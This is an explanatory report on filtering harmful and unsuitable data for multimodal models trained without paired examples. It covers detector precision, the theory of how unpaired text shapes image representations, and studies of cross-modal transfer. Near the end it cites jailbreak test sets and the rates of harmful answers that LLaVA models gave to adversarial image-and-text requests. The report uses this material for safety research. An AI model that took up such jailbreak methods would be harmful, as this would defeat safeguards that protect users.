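# Screening harmful and unsuitable data when multimodal models are trained without paired examples

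## Paired data, unpaired data, and what counts as harmful or unsuitable

Multimodal models are AI systems that handle more than one kind of data, or modality, most often images, text and audio. Developers train them on very large collections, much of the material scraped from the web. These collections include material that nobody would choose to train on, such as images of child abuse, instructions for making weapons, private medical records and junk. Screening means examining a collection to find such items, and filtering means removing the items that screening flags. Engineers have screened and filtered text alone and captioned images for years, but they have much less experience with models that learn from separate collections of images, text and audio in which no item is matched with any other.

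### Encoders and shared representations

A photograph of a dog barking at a postman is a grid of coloured dots, a recording of the scene is a wave of air pressure, and the sentence "a dog is barking at the postman" is a string of letters. A computer has no direct way to compare them. An encoder is the part of a model that turns an input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts the encoder until similar inputs get similar embeddings, so the embeddings of two terrier photographs end up close together and the embedding of a teapot photograph ends up far from both.

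Modalities have a shared representation when a model maps related inputs, such as a photograph, a recording and a sentence about the same dog, to nearby points in a single space of numbers. The term also covers models that process images and text with the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whether or not the embeddings of matching images and text are close together. Developers want this sharing because what a model learns about dogs from text can improve how it handles pictures of them. Bad text data can likewise harm how the model handles images.

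### Three training regimes

*Better Together* (Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three regimes by how much the developer knows about which items belong together. In paired data, every item has a known partner in the other modality. For example, a photograph of a guinea pig might come with a caption describing it. The standard example of a model trained this way is CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021. Its training pulled each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

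In unpaired data with class labels, each item has a label but is not paired with an item in the other modality. For example, one collection may contain a photograph labeled "guinea pig" and another a sentence labeled "guinea pig", with no claim that the sentence describes the photograph. A classifier shared by both modalities can still use the labels to learn that the photograph and the sentence concern the same animal.

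Without labels, a developer has only a set of images and a separate set of text. They can run both through the same weights, as Gupta and colleagues do with their Unpaired Multimodal Learner, or take two separately trained encoders and search for a map between their spaces. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its method sorts each set of embeddings into 30 clusters and looks for the matching of clusters that makes the two sets most alike in internal layout. For example, if dogs are near wolves and far from teapots in both spaces, that helps match the dog images to the dog text. The method then alternates between estimating which image goes with which text and rotating one space to fit those estimates.

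The result is coarse. Schnaus and colleagues measured the share of texts that rank above an image's true caption, where guessing gives 50%. Across 21 combinations of image and text encoders on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, the average was 15.4%, compared with 0.06% for CLIP. A month later, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, pooled seven image-encoder configurations and three text encoders before searching for the map, and cut the average error on their own COCO test from 14.57% to 0.99%. But their aligned encoders named the right class only 19.6% of the time, averaged over ten image datasets. The COCO tests also favor the method, because the images and texts come from one dataset and cover the same sorts of scene. Schnaus and colleagues also recovered coarse structure with captions from a different dataset of described photographs, but separate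 raw scrapes of images and text may have far less in common.

Researchers use "unpaired" loosely, and the differences matter for screening. *Learning Shared Representations from Unpaired Data* (Yacobi, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) relies on a small number of pairs, in one demonstration 100 pairs alongside 10,000 unpaired items. *MSP* (Moseley, Reza and colleagues, 2026) reserves "paired" for two non-text modalities from the same source, such as the picture and sound of one video. Its system never trains on such pairs, but it does train on images with text and on audio with text, so a filter could still use the text.

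### Why developers want unpaired data

Developers train on unpaired data mostly because there is so much of it. *Unsupervised Vision-and-Language Pre-training via Retrieval-based Multi-Granular Alignment* (2022) argued early on that captioned sets such as COCO need expensive human annotation, while text corpora and image collections are readily available on the web. CLIP needed 400 million pairs. Moseley and colleagues add that the cost of paired data grows combinatorially with the number of modalities. Three modalities allow three kinds of two-way pair, and six allow fifteen.

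Medicine is the usual example of a field where image-text pairs may not exist at all. *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, lists the obstacles: scans need costly equipment, protocols differ between hospitals, annotation takes specialists' time, and many public image sets have no clinical text or only template captions. CheXpert Plus, one of the larger paired sets and the one *DuoJEPA* (2026) uses for training, has 223,228 chest radiographs with reports, from 64,725 patients. CLIP was trained on about 1,800 times as many pairs. *LLM-Guided Diagnostic Evidence Alignment for Medical Vision-Language Pretraining under Limited Pairing* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method for settings with few matched scans and reports but many unmatched ones.

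Paired data remains useful even when unpaired data is plentiful. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained small classifiers on images and recordings of four digits each. One answer the classifiers had to predict was the last digit of the sum of a number in the image and a number in the audio, so neither modality alone was any help. Extra unpaired examples never improved predictions of that digit, and pairs began to help only after there were roughly 2,900 of them. Unpaired data did help with answers that a single modality could supply. Developers who can get some pairs will probably use them, so real training collections are likely to mix paired and unpaired data.

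### Harmful data, unsuitable data, and the hard cases

Harmful data are items that are illegal, abusive or dangerous, or that teach a model to produce such material. Unsuitable data are lawful but wrong for the purpose because they are private, used without consent, mislabelled or irrelevant. Where the boundary falls depends on the purpose. Runway makes video-generation models, and its *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes how it keeps sexual content out of its training data, whether the content shows minors or adults, though much of the adult material is lawful. A developer building a model for a sexual-health clinic might need some of that adult material.

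For a screener it is more useful to sort the material by what has to be recognised.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) names child sexual abuse material (CSAM), terrorist content and the unauthorised use of protected works as illegal content. Providers of general-purpose models must use this template to publish a summary of their training content. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers need only describe their measures against illegal content in general terms, so a reader can learn that a filter exists without learning how much it misses.

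Google finds known CSAM by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already identified, and uses AI to look for new material. New material can be harder to judge. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes a San Francisco father who photographed his son's infection to keep track of it. A nurse then asked the parents for pictures that a doctor could look at before a video appointment, and his wife sent some. Google's software flagged the photographs after his phone backed them up, and Google disabled his account. The police investigated and found no crime. The reporter, who saw the pictures, thought the decision to flag them was understandable. A second father, in Houston, cleared himself by showing a detective his messages with the pediatrician. Google was scanning user accounts, but someone screening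 unpaired images for a training set has to judge the same kind of photograph without messages that explain why it was taken.

**Abusive or sexual content.** The screener has to judge an item's purpose as well as its content. A news photograph of a massacre may differ very little from a photograph that celebrates one. The closest measurements come from text alone. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into safe, topical (discussing a harm) and toxic (promoting it), and puts 2.1–4.1% of web corpora in the toxic class. Its detector, a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o model, found 87% of the toxic sexual pages in a test set but only 61% of the toxic pages on hate and violence. The paper attributes the lower figure to pages that only report an incident. Such pages also account for most of the wrong flags from a smaller classifier trained on the prompt's labels.

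Text that quotes a slur to condemn it poses a similar problem. Filters that mistake it for hate speech delete the writing of people arguing against abuse. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors can do the same. They gave several systems hateful posts together with replies that quoted and rebutted them. GPT-4 labelled about 9% of the replies as hate speech, give or take five points, and the toxicity score from Perspective, a widely used moderation tool, wrongly flagged 20%. Across hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.5% of the rebuttals when it had correctly recognised the mention and 15.8% when it had not. These are old models, and newer ones may well do better.

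**Dangerous instructions.** In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a text collection before training. Screeners have to judge whether an item would help someone do harm, which is difficult when it teaches defence by explaining attack. Mendu and colleagues class detailed guides to financial fraud as "toxic" and tutorials on ethical hacking as "topical", although a tutorial on breaking into one's own network would work about as well on someone else's.

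Developers can screen out some personal data by source. OpenAI (2025), for example, excludes websites that mainly aggregate personal information. They have to judge the rest item by item, which is difficult because a telephone number looks the same whether it belongs to a mayor's office or to someone hiding from a violent partner. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) mentions filters that reduce personal information in training data but doesn't give their error rates.

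An image's pixels don't show whether the photographer consented to its use, so the screener needs to know where the image came from. The Commission accordingly asks in its template how providers honour opt-outs from text and data mining, both before and during collection. If a photographer opts out on her own website and a fan reposts the picture on a site with no such notice, the copy carries no record of her refusal. Material used without consent can be both unsuitable and harmful, because the Commission counts unauthorised use of protected works as illegal content.

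Items can be unsuitable because they are wrong or irrelevant. A viceroy butterfly looks much like a monarch but has an extra line across the hindwing, so most people would miss the mistake if one were tagged "monarch". In the labelled regime, the tag is the only link between images and text. Irrelevance is harder to define. Gupta and colleagues found that adding a semantically unrelated modality did not improve on training with one modality alone. Yet a sentence about elephants may be useful beside an image collection with no elephants in it, because their framework does not require every class to appear in every modality.

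### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Recall is the share of target items that a detector finds. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are targets. Recall and the false positive rate describe how a detector behaves on a given kind of data at a given setting. Precision also depends on how common the targets are, so when they are rare, it can be low even if recall is high and the false positive rate is low.

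Suppose 1 in 10,000 items in a collection of a billion is a target, and a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target items | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Acceptable items | 9,999,000 | 989,901,000 | 999,900,000 |

The filtered collection still contains 5,000 targets. The detector has wrongly flagged about 10 million items, so its precision is 95,000 out of 10,094,000, or 0.94%. A human reviewer would open about 106 files for each target found. At ten seconds a file, reviewing all the flagged files would take about 28,000 hours.

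A developer could delete everything flagged without reviewing it. This would remove only 1% of the collection, which would be acceptable if the wrong flags fell at random, but they tend to fall on hard cases such as clinical photographs, news reports, and replies to bigots. Cutting the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, would raise precision to about 49%, but the detector would still miss the same 5,000 targets. To catch more of them with the same detector, the developer has to flag more readily, which also produces more wrong flags.

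The same imaginary detector would be much more precise if its targets were more common. At the 2.1–4.1% that Mendu and colleagues report for toxic web pages, its precision would be 67–80%. Because precision depends on how common the target is, a published figure is a poor guide to precision on a different collection. Their prompt scored 87% on 491 test pages, of which up to a third were toxic. A raw crawl has a far smaller share of toxic pages, which would tend to lower precision, although most of its harmless pages are also easier to clear than those in the test.

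Recall is harder to check because it requires knowing which targets the detector missed. Before building that test set, Mendu and colleagues tried a deliberately broad prompt on around 200 known target pages, and it caught all of them. They then used it to narrow a million pages to about 50,000 candidates. Zero misses in 200 is still compatible with a miss rate of about 1.5%, and the check covered only pages the team had already found.

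## How unpaired data change a shared representation

A toxic page that gets past a text filter can affect how a model handles images. The Unpaired Multimodal Learner of Gupta and colleagues is a good system for studying this effect because its image and text sides share only some weights. The method uses unmatched data from one modality to improve a model of another, and in most experiments text improves an image model.

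### Inside the Unpaired Multimodal Learner

Suppose a developer has a folder of bird photographs and a separate folder of sentences about birds. Each training step draws a random batch from each folder. An image encoder, $f_X$, turns the photographs into embeddings, and a text encoder, $f_Y$, does the same for the sentences. Both sets of embeddings then go through one shared network, $h$. The method's project page, *Unpaired Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025), calls this network "the sole coupling between modalities".

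If the data have no labels, each modality gets its own decoder, $g_X$ or $g_Y$. The decoder tries to reconstruct the input or to predict the next piece of it, such as the next patch of a photograph or the next word of a sentence. Training minimises the sum of the two errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlabelled}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\ell\big(g_X(h(f_X(x))),\,x\big) + \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\ell\big(g_Y(h(f_Y(y))),\,y\big)$$

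Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over a collection and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Neither term compares a photograph with a sentence.

If the data have labels, a single classifier $c$ replaces the decoders and predicts the label of every item, whichever folder it came from. With $t_x$ and $t_y$ for the correct labels, and $\ell_{CE}$ for a penalty that grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability, the loss is:

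$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{labelled}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\ell_{CE}\big(c(h(f_X(x))),\,t_x\big) + \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\ell_{CE}\big(c(h(f_Y(y))),\,t_y\big)$$

Training then computes a gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. The image error produces adjustments for the image encoder, and the text error produces adjustments for the text encoder. Both errors produce adjustments for the shared network, and the training code adds these together after multiplying the text error by a constant that sets how much it counts.

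The text affects the image encoder only indirectly, by changing $h$. At the next step, the image error passes back through the changed $h$ to the image encoder. A sentence about eagles can therefore alter how the model encodes a photograph of an eagle, although nothing in the training data links the two.

At the end, the developer discards the text encoder and text decoder and trains a simple classifier on the image representation $h(f_X(x))$. The finished model accepts only images. Any effect the text had on $h$ remains, but a tester can no longer probe it through a text input.

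The text measurably affects the model. In the labelled version, Gupta and colleagues found that the classifier's weights for each class lined up with the average embedding of the text about that class. *Unpaired Multimodal Representation Learning* also reports individual neurons whose activity rises and falls together for images and text, and this correlation strengthens during training. Researchers had already found such neurons in CLIP, but that model was trained on captioned images.

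### Why the method needs no pairs

To estimate the average height of Dutch adults, a researcher could measure a thousand people with a tape and a different thousand with a laser. Nobody needs to appear in both groups, because both sets of measurements bear on the same average. Gupta and colleagues make the same argument about images and text with a linear model:

$$X_i = A_{c,i}\,\theta_c + A_{x,i}\,\theta_x + \varepsilon_{X,i}$$

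$$Y_j = B_{c,j}\,\theta_c + B_{y,j}\,\theta_y + \varepsilon_{Y,j}$$

$X_i$ is an image and $Y_j$ is a piece of text. The shared factors $\theta_c$, such as the shape of an eagle's beak, affect both. The factors $\theta_x$, such as lighting, affect only images, and the factors $\theta_y$, such as grammar, affect only text. The matrices $A$ and $B$ set how much each item reveals about each factor, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise.

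Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity. For a single quantity measured with Gaussian noise, it is one divided by the noise variance, so a measurement with a variance of 4 has information 1/4. For several unknowns, it is a matrix that gives the information along every direction, meaning every weighted combination of the unknowns.

Information from independent collections adds up. Let $g_X$ be the slope of the images' log-likelihood (how fast the log of the data's probability changes as the shared factors change) and $g_Y$ the slope for the text. The slope for both collections together is $g_X + g_Y$, and Fisher information is the average of its square:

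$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_X+g_Y)(g_X+g_Y)^\top\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[g_X g_X^\top\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[g_Y g_Y^\top\big] = I_X + I_Y$$

The cross terms vanish because the two slopes are independent and each averages zero. The derivation never matches an image with a text.

Theorem 1 in the paper concerns all the shared factors at once. If at least one text item carries information about every shared direction (its matrix $B_{c,j}$ has full rank), then

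$$I_X + I_Y \succ I_X \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{X,Y}) \prec \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_X)$$

where both variances are those of the estimated shared factors, and the curved signs mean that the inequality holds in every direction. Adding text makes the estimate more certain everywhere. The condition is a tall order, since no real sentence bears on everything that images and text have in common, and the paper concedes this.

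Theorem 2 therefore takes one direction, $v$, at a time. If some text item carries any information about it ($B_{c,j}v \neq 0$), then

$$v^\top (I_X + I_Y)\,v > v^\top I_X\,v$$

The variance along $v$ is then guaranteed to fall if the images alone leave $v$ at least partly undetermined. If the images already determine it, the proof needs a further technical condition. The algebra also assumes that the data can separate the shared factors from the modality-specific ones. Real text might not allow this separation, and a model could treat a habit of one group of writers as a fact about the world.

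According to a third theorem, if text reveals a direction that images miss, an extra text item helps more along that direction than an extra image, even when the goal is only an image model. Gupta and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. Training on 5,000 items from each of two modalities reconstructed the first modality better than training on 10,000 items of the first alone. They designed the data to favour this result by showing nine-tenths of the shared factors at one-twentieth strength in the first modality's training data.

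### When the text is wrong

Invented numbers show what happens when the text misleads. The death cap is a deadly mushroom that foragers sometimes mistake for an edible one. Let one shared direction run from 0 (poisonous) to 1 (edible). Photographs reveal little about poison, so give the images information of 1 and let them point to 0. Foraging guides discuss edibility directly, so give the text information of 50 and let it point to 1. The best estimate weights each source by its information:

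$$\hat\theta = \frac{1 \times 0 + 50 \times 1}{1 + 50} = \frac{50}{51} \approx 0.98$$

The variance falls from 1 to 1/51, or about 0.02. The text has made the model's estimate much more precise, which helps if the mushroom really is edible. If it is a death cap and the guides are wrong, that precise estimate is seven standard errors from the truth.

The variance is 1/51 in both cases. In the linear model, Fisher information depends on how much could be learned from each item and how noisy it is, not on the text's content. The theorems guarantee a more certain estimate, but whether it is also more accurate depends on their assumption that both collections reflect the same $\theta_c$.

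Suppose instead that the text reflects $\theta_c + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a skew. Write $a$ for the information in the images and $b$ for the information in the text. The expected squared error of the joint estimate is

$$\frac{1}{a+b} + \left(\frac{b}{a+b}\right)^2 \delta^2$$

The first term is the variance and the second comes from the skew. With $a = 1$ and $b = 50$:

| Skew in the text | Expected squared error, images alone | Expected squared error, images and text |
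|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.86 |

Mildly skewed text still helps, because estimates from the images alone are so uncertain, but it starts to hurt at a skew of about 1.01. Collecting more such text shrinks the first term but pushes the second towards $\delta^2$, so past a certain point extra text only increases the model's confidence in a wrong estimate.

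Most collections mix sound and bad data. If 2% of the text information about a mushroom comes from guides with a skew of 1 and the rest is sound, the estimate moves by only about 0.02. But sound text dilutes bad text only on the subjects it covers. If one bad guide is the only text about an obscure mushroom, it supplies all the text information about that mushroom, and if the images carry no information about it either, the guide alone determines the estimate. This complicates screening because, in this model, removing every image of a subject lowers $a$, which gives more weight to whatever the text collection holds on that subject.

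Much harmful text is accurate, and the risk comes from the method working as intended. Accurate instructions for making a nerve agent have no skew, so the theorems apply to them in full and imply that the model will get better at whatever the instructions share with images.

The analysis above uses linear algebra, but real networks are nonlinear. It suggests where unpaired data should matter most, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

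### What the experiments measured

The best-known result of Gupta and colleagues used labelled, unpaired data. They gave the model one labelled photograph per class in nine standard image-classification tests, on subjects such as cars, aircraft, pets and flowers. Adding unpaired text raised average accuracy from 45.52% with images alone to 51.36%. The image encoder was DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without captions, and the text encoder was OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model.

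Gupta and colleagues froze the weights of both encoders in this test, so the text changed only the classifier that sorts the image embeddings, not the embeddings themselves. About half of the gain came from setting the classifier's initial weights for each class to the average embedding of the text about that class. In a version of the test that adds ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy rose from 44.62% to 47.58% with joint training alone, and to 50.50% when the classifier started from the text-based weights as well.

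The gain shrinks as the number of images grows. With four photographs per class, accuracy on the nine tests rose from 65.84% to 68.53%. With the full training sets and frozen encoders, it rose from 83.40% to 84.22%. The linear model predicts this pattern because the weight on the text, $b/(a+b)$, falls as $a$ grows. By the same reasoning, harmful text should have the most influence on subjects with few images.

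When Gupta and colleagues also trained the image encoder, average accuracy on the full training sets rose from 81.54% to 83.99%, though it fell on one of the nine tests. This comes closer to showing that text can alter an image representation, because the image encoder was adapting to a classifier that the text had helped to shape.

The effects were smaller with unlabelled data, which are the closest match to separate raw scrapes of images and text. Across eight datasets, adding a second modality raised accuracy by between 0.35 points (detecting humour in talks) and 3.62 points (detecting sarcasm in television clips).

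Audio gained more. On a test with 19 kinds of environmental sound and one labelled clip of each, adding unpaired images and text raised accuracy from 28.78% with audio alone to 44.46%. But with four clips of each sound, adding only images lowered accuracy from 52.22% to 50.00%.

In a side experiment, Gupta and colleagues varied the mix from one text batch per four image batches to four text batches per image batch. On a test of scene photographs, with one photograph per class, accuracy was 42.60% at the first setting and 42.04% at the last. Including the text mattered far more than how often it was used. Nobody has repeated this with harmful text, but the result is a reason to doubt that developers could make a bad text collection safe by using it less often instead of cleaning it.

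For the image-classification tests, Gupta and colleagues produced text by filling each class name into templates such as "a photo of a ..." or by having the language model GPT-3 describe what the class looks like. One resulting sentence was "A Sphynx is a hairless cat breed known for its soft, warm skin." Every sentence was on topic and correctly labeled, which makes this text very different from a web scrape. The researchers tested mostly classification and left open whether images can also help with text tasks.

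In the experiment with unrelated text, the images showed scenes and the text described cars. One-shot accuracy was 35.27% with this text, 34.15% with images alone and 41.79% with relevant text. With more photographs per class, the irrelevant text made no difference or lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Irrelevant text may therefore be fairly harmless to an image model, at least in this setup. Misleading text on the same topic as the images is more worrying, but Gupta and colleagues leave it to future work because, they argue, nobody has yet defined what it means for two whole collections to conflict. They also did not test harmful content. Researchers have measured how harmful behaviour spreads between modalities, but in other kinds of model.

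### Do images and text converge on their own?

The Unpaired Multimodal Learner relies on images and text being views of the same underlying reality. Huh and colleagues proposed a stronger version of this idea in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on a common picture of the world, whichever modality they learn from. If that is right, representations of text and images already have largely the same structure before joint training, and data in one modality should easily influence how a model represents the other.

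Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each item, they found the ten nearest images in an image model's space and the ten nearest captions in a language model's space, then counted how many items appeared in both lists. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the model families that Gupta and colleagues used. The overlap was 0.135, or between one and two items in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. It fell to 0.008 when they searched among 15 million items instead.

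That is still far above chance, but pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same larger searches. With more candidates, an image model can reasonably match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow with the collection, always covering 1% of the items, the agreement between images and text held steady. This suggests that both kinds of model group cars together but arrange them differently within the group. Text and audio showed the same pattern in a smaller test.

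Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, defend part of the original claim. Koepke and colleagues had found that newer language models no longer match image models more closely as they get stronger, but Herbst and colleagues found that they do if the captions are clean and informative. On two sets of well-captioned photographs, the overlap exceeded 0.3, which is higher than CLIP's, although two models of the same modality reached about 0.5. But they also used 1,024 items at a time, so they measured the coarse kind of agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about rankings of models. Language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and correcting for this changes the rankings.

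Unpaired images and text probably pass on coarse information most easily, such as which categories go together, more than the detail inside a category. This does little to reduce the risk of harmful transfer, because an association between an ethnic group and crime is also very coarse. The measurements also come from separately trained models, and training with shared weights may well produce finer agreement.

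### Aligning two finished maps with a few pairs

Yacobi and colleagues leave each modality's structure unchanged and align the two modalities afterwards. Their method, Spectral Universal Embedding, starts from the embeddings of pretrained encoders and has three steps.

The method first treats each collection as a network in which similar items are neighbours, and models a random walk from neighbour to neighbour. A walk that starts among photographs of hockey will stay among them for a while before reaching photographs of kitchens. The method computes the broadest patterns in these walks as eigenvectors, which give each item its new coordinates. Images and text go through this step separately.

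The two maps should now have similar shapes, but one may be flipped or rotated relative to the other. The second step corrects this by applying canonical correlation analysis to a small set of known pairs. This standard technique finds the axes along which paired items agree best. In the third step, a small network adjusts the text map until its distribution matches that of the images, without using any pairs.

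The pairs are indispensable. In the 100-pair demonstration on COCO, the right image was among the top ten of 400 for 33.25% of captions, compared with 3.75% without the step that uses the pairs and 2.5% by chance. Standard contrastive training, the method CLIP uses, reached 12.20% on the same 100 pairs, so the unpaired data also improved retrieval substantially, but only once the pairs had fixed the orientation.

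Unpaired text has fewer ways to affect the images in this design than in one with shared weights. The method learns its image map from images alone, and text can change an image's final position only through the linear alignment in the second step. A screener can read a hundred pairs in an afternoon, and doing so is worthwhile because those few pairs orient both maps.

However, joining the maps creates a different risk. Yacobi and colleagues connected their shared space to a face generator trained only on images, which then produced faces from written descriptions. If such a generator were trained on unscreened images, a user could generate similar content by describing it, even though nobody had captioned the images.

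### What pretrained encoders bring with them

Gupta et al. and Yacobi et al. both build on encoders that others trained. A developer who follows their approach and screens every item in both datasets has still not screened the data used to train DINOv2 or OpenLLaMA. DINOv2's developers curated its images by their own criteria, which may differ from those of later users. The survey *Self-Supervised Multimodal Learning* (2023) makes the related point that the quality of external models limited the results of earlier unpaired methods that relied on them.

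The choice of encoder affects the results. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, OpenLLaMA-3B helped image classifiers more than three older language models did. In Yacobi and colleagues' experiments, replacing both encoders with smaller versions lowered the retrieval score on COCO from 34.25% to 30.00%. These differences concern useful knowledge. Harmful associations in an encoder would presumably transfer in the same way, but neither group looked for them.

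A pretrained model can influence another modality even when the new text contains almost no information. *Can One Modality Model Synergize Training of Other Modality Models?* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) trained an image classifier while pulling its embeddings towards the embeddings that BERT, a language model from Google, produced for one sentence per class. The sentences, such as "This is about Class 4", didn't describe the classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, still rose from 96.01% to 97.09%. A filter would find nothing to remove in those sentences, and because they didn't describe the classes, the gain came from BERT or from the training method. It may have come mostly from the method, since ten fixed and distinct targets might help a classifier whichever model produced them.

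Gupta and colleagues provide stronger evidence that knowledge crosses over, because they transferred weights from a text model to an image model. They built an image classifier whose middle layers started as BERT's, with a new input layer that converted image patches into a form those layers could process. They trained it on ImageNet, once with BERT's layers frozen throughout and once with all the layers eventually free to change. Compared with training from scratch, the relative gain in accuracy was 42.7% in one setup, where accuracy stayed below 20%, and 1.4% in the other, where it was between 55% and 60%. BERT had learned from text alone, so in this experiment text influenced an image model without being in that model's training data.

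A frozen encoder keeps whatever it learned from its original training data, since later training on clean data can't change its weights. The layers on top can learn to ignore some of what it supplies, but neither of the two losses requires them to. Developers also have a practical reason to freeze an encoder, because it takes less compute and can work about as well. On photographs of cars, Gupta and colleagues got 84.87% with a frozen text encoder and 84.23% when they let it train. A developer who filtered weapons information out of a text collection, as Chen and colleagues did, and then used an off-the-shelf language model as the text encoder would be relying on whatever filtering that model's developer had done, if any.

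## Evidence that harmful content in one kind of data affects another

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether harmful text affects an image model trained without pairs. Such a test would use two text collections, identical except that one contains harmful material, and train an image model alongside each without any pairs. It would then discard the text side and compare how the two image models behave. Gupta and colleagues have most of the tools for this test, and with frozen encoders the runs would take little compute. But they used only harmless text, and they describe their result as an "existence proof" that unpaired data can help in some settings. The claim that harmful text damages an image model trained this way therefore rests on theory and on experiments with other kinds of model.

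Most of those experiments use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Developers usually build one by connecting an image encoder to a language model and training the connection on captioned images. The model has therefore already been trained to match pictures with words before a researcher adds harmful material or tries to remove it, which probably makes transfer easier than in unpaired training.

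Gupta and colleagues give a rough idea of how much paired training increases the effect of text on an image classifier. When the image and text encoders were trained separately, one extra image helped a classifier of pet photographs about as much as 1,034 words of text. With CLIP's encoders, which learned from captioned images, it took only 228 words, so each word helped about four and a half times as much relative to an image. CLIP differs from the other encoders in other ways too, so the ratio is only a guide to how heavily to discount the results below.

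### Facts taught in one modality

The study closest in design to the missing experiment concerns private rather than abusive data. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented 100 people, each with a name, a favourite number, 100 synthetic photographs and 100 written descriptions. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small vision-language model from Google, on only the photographs or only the descriptions. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. They then tested the model on new photographs and new descriptions.

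After training on descriptions, the model correctly named everyone from a new description and about 35% of people from a photograph. After training on photographs, it named everyone from a new photograph and 62–68% from a description.

Some of the correct names could be guesses. The team chose names to suit each person's gender and demographic group, with 16 combinations in all, so a model that had learned the list of names could get perhaps one in six right from a face alone. The favourite numbers are better evidence that personal information crossed between modalities, because they were random. A model trained on the numbers only with descriptions gave the right number for 31% of photographs, and one trained on them only with photographs did so for 50% of descriptions.

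Gemma 3 had already learned from paired examples, and transfer between modalities improved when Wen and colleagues added captioned pictures of other synthetic people. Captioned photographs from COCO made little difference. Larger models learned more in both modalities but did not close the gap between the two. If transfer depends on having pairs about similar subjects, a model that has never seen any pairs should show less transfer.

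### Safety training with text alone

In 2024, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, asked whether text alone could make a vision-language model refuse harmful requests that involve images. They used unlearning, which trains a finished model to stop producing certain outputs, on LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. Both models had already connected images to text through paired training. The team changed only the language model inside each one, using this loss:

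$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}} + \ell_{\text{refuse}} + \ell_{\text{keep}}$$

The term $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ is small when the model assigns high probability to a harmful answer, so the minus sign trains the model to avoid that answer. The second term trains it to give a stock refusal instead, and the third keeps its answers to ordinary questions close to those of the original model.

The table gives the share of adversarial image-and-text requests that drew a harmful answer, as judged by LlamaGuard, an automatic safety classifier.

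| Model and test set | Original | After unlearning with text | After unlearning with images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, Jailbreak in Pieces | 75.7% | 7.5% | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, miniJailbreakV | 37.5% | 1.8% | 21.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, Jailbreak in Pieces | 54.9% | 2.1% | 26.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6, miniJailbreakV | 40.7% | 1.6% | 20.0% |

Training on text alone worked better than training on images and text together, but the image-and-text set was small and narrow, and Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage. The training in the third column used no images, yet it dramatically changed the models' answers to requests with images, while barely changing their accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures.

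Without the minus sign and the refusal term, the formula describes training on harmful text. In these models, a language model writes every answer, so if training on text can stop harmful answers to images, it can probably also cause them. But learning to refuse is much easier than learning the many separate things that harmful text might teach, because a single stock refusal suits thousands of requests. An image classifier trained with unpaired text doesn't write answers, so harmful text can't affect it in this way.

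Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, repeated the text experiment on LLaVA-1.5 and two models that combine images and text differently, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS. All three had been through paired training. Unlearning with text cut the rate of harmful answers to image requests to below 5% in each model. But the image requests in this test were pictures of written words, so the models may have read them and treated them as text.

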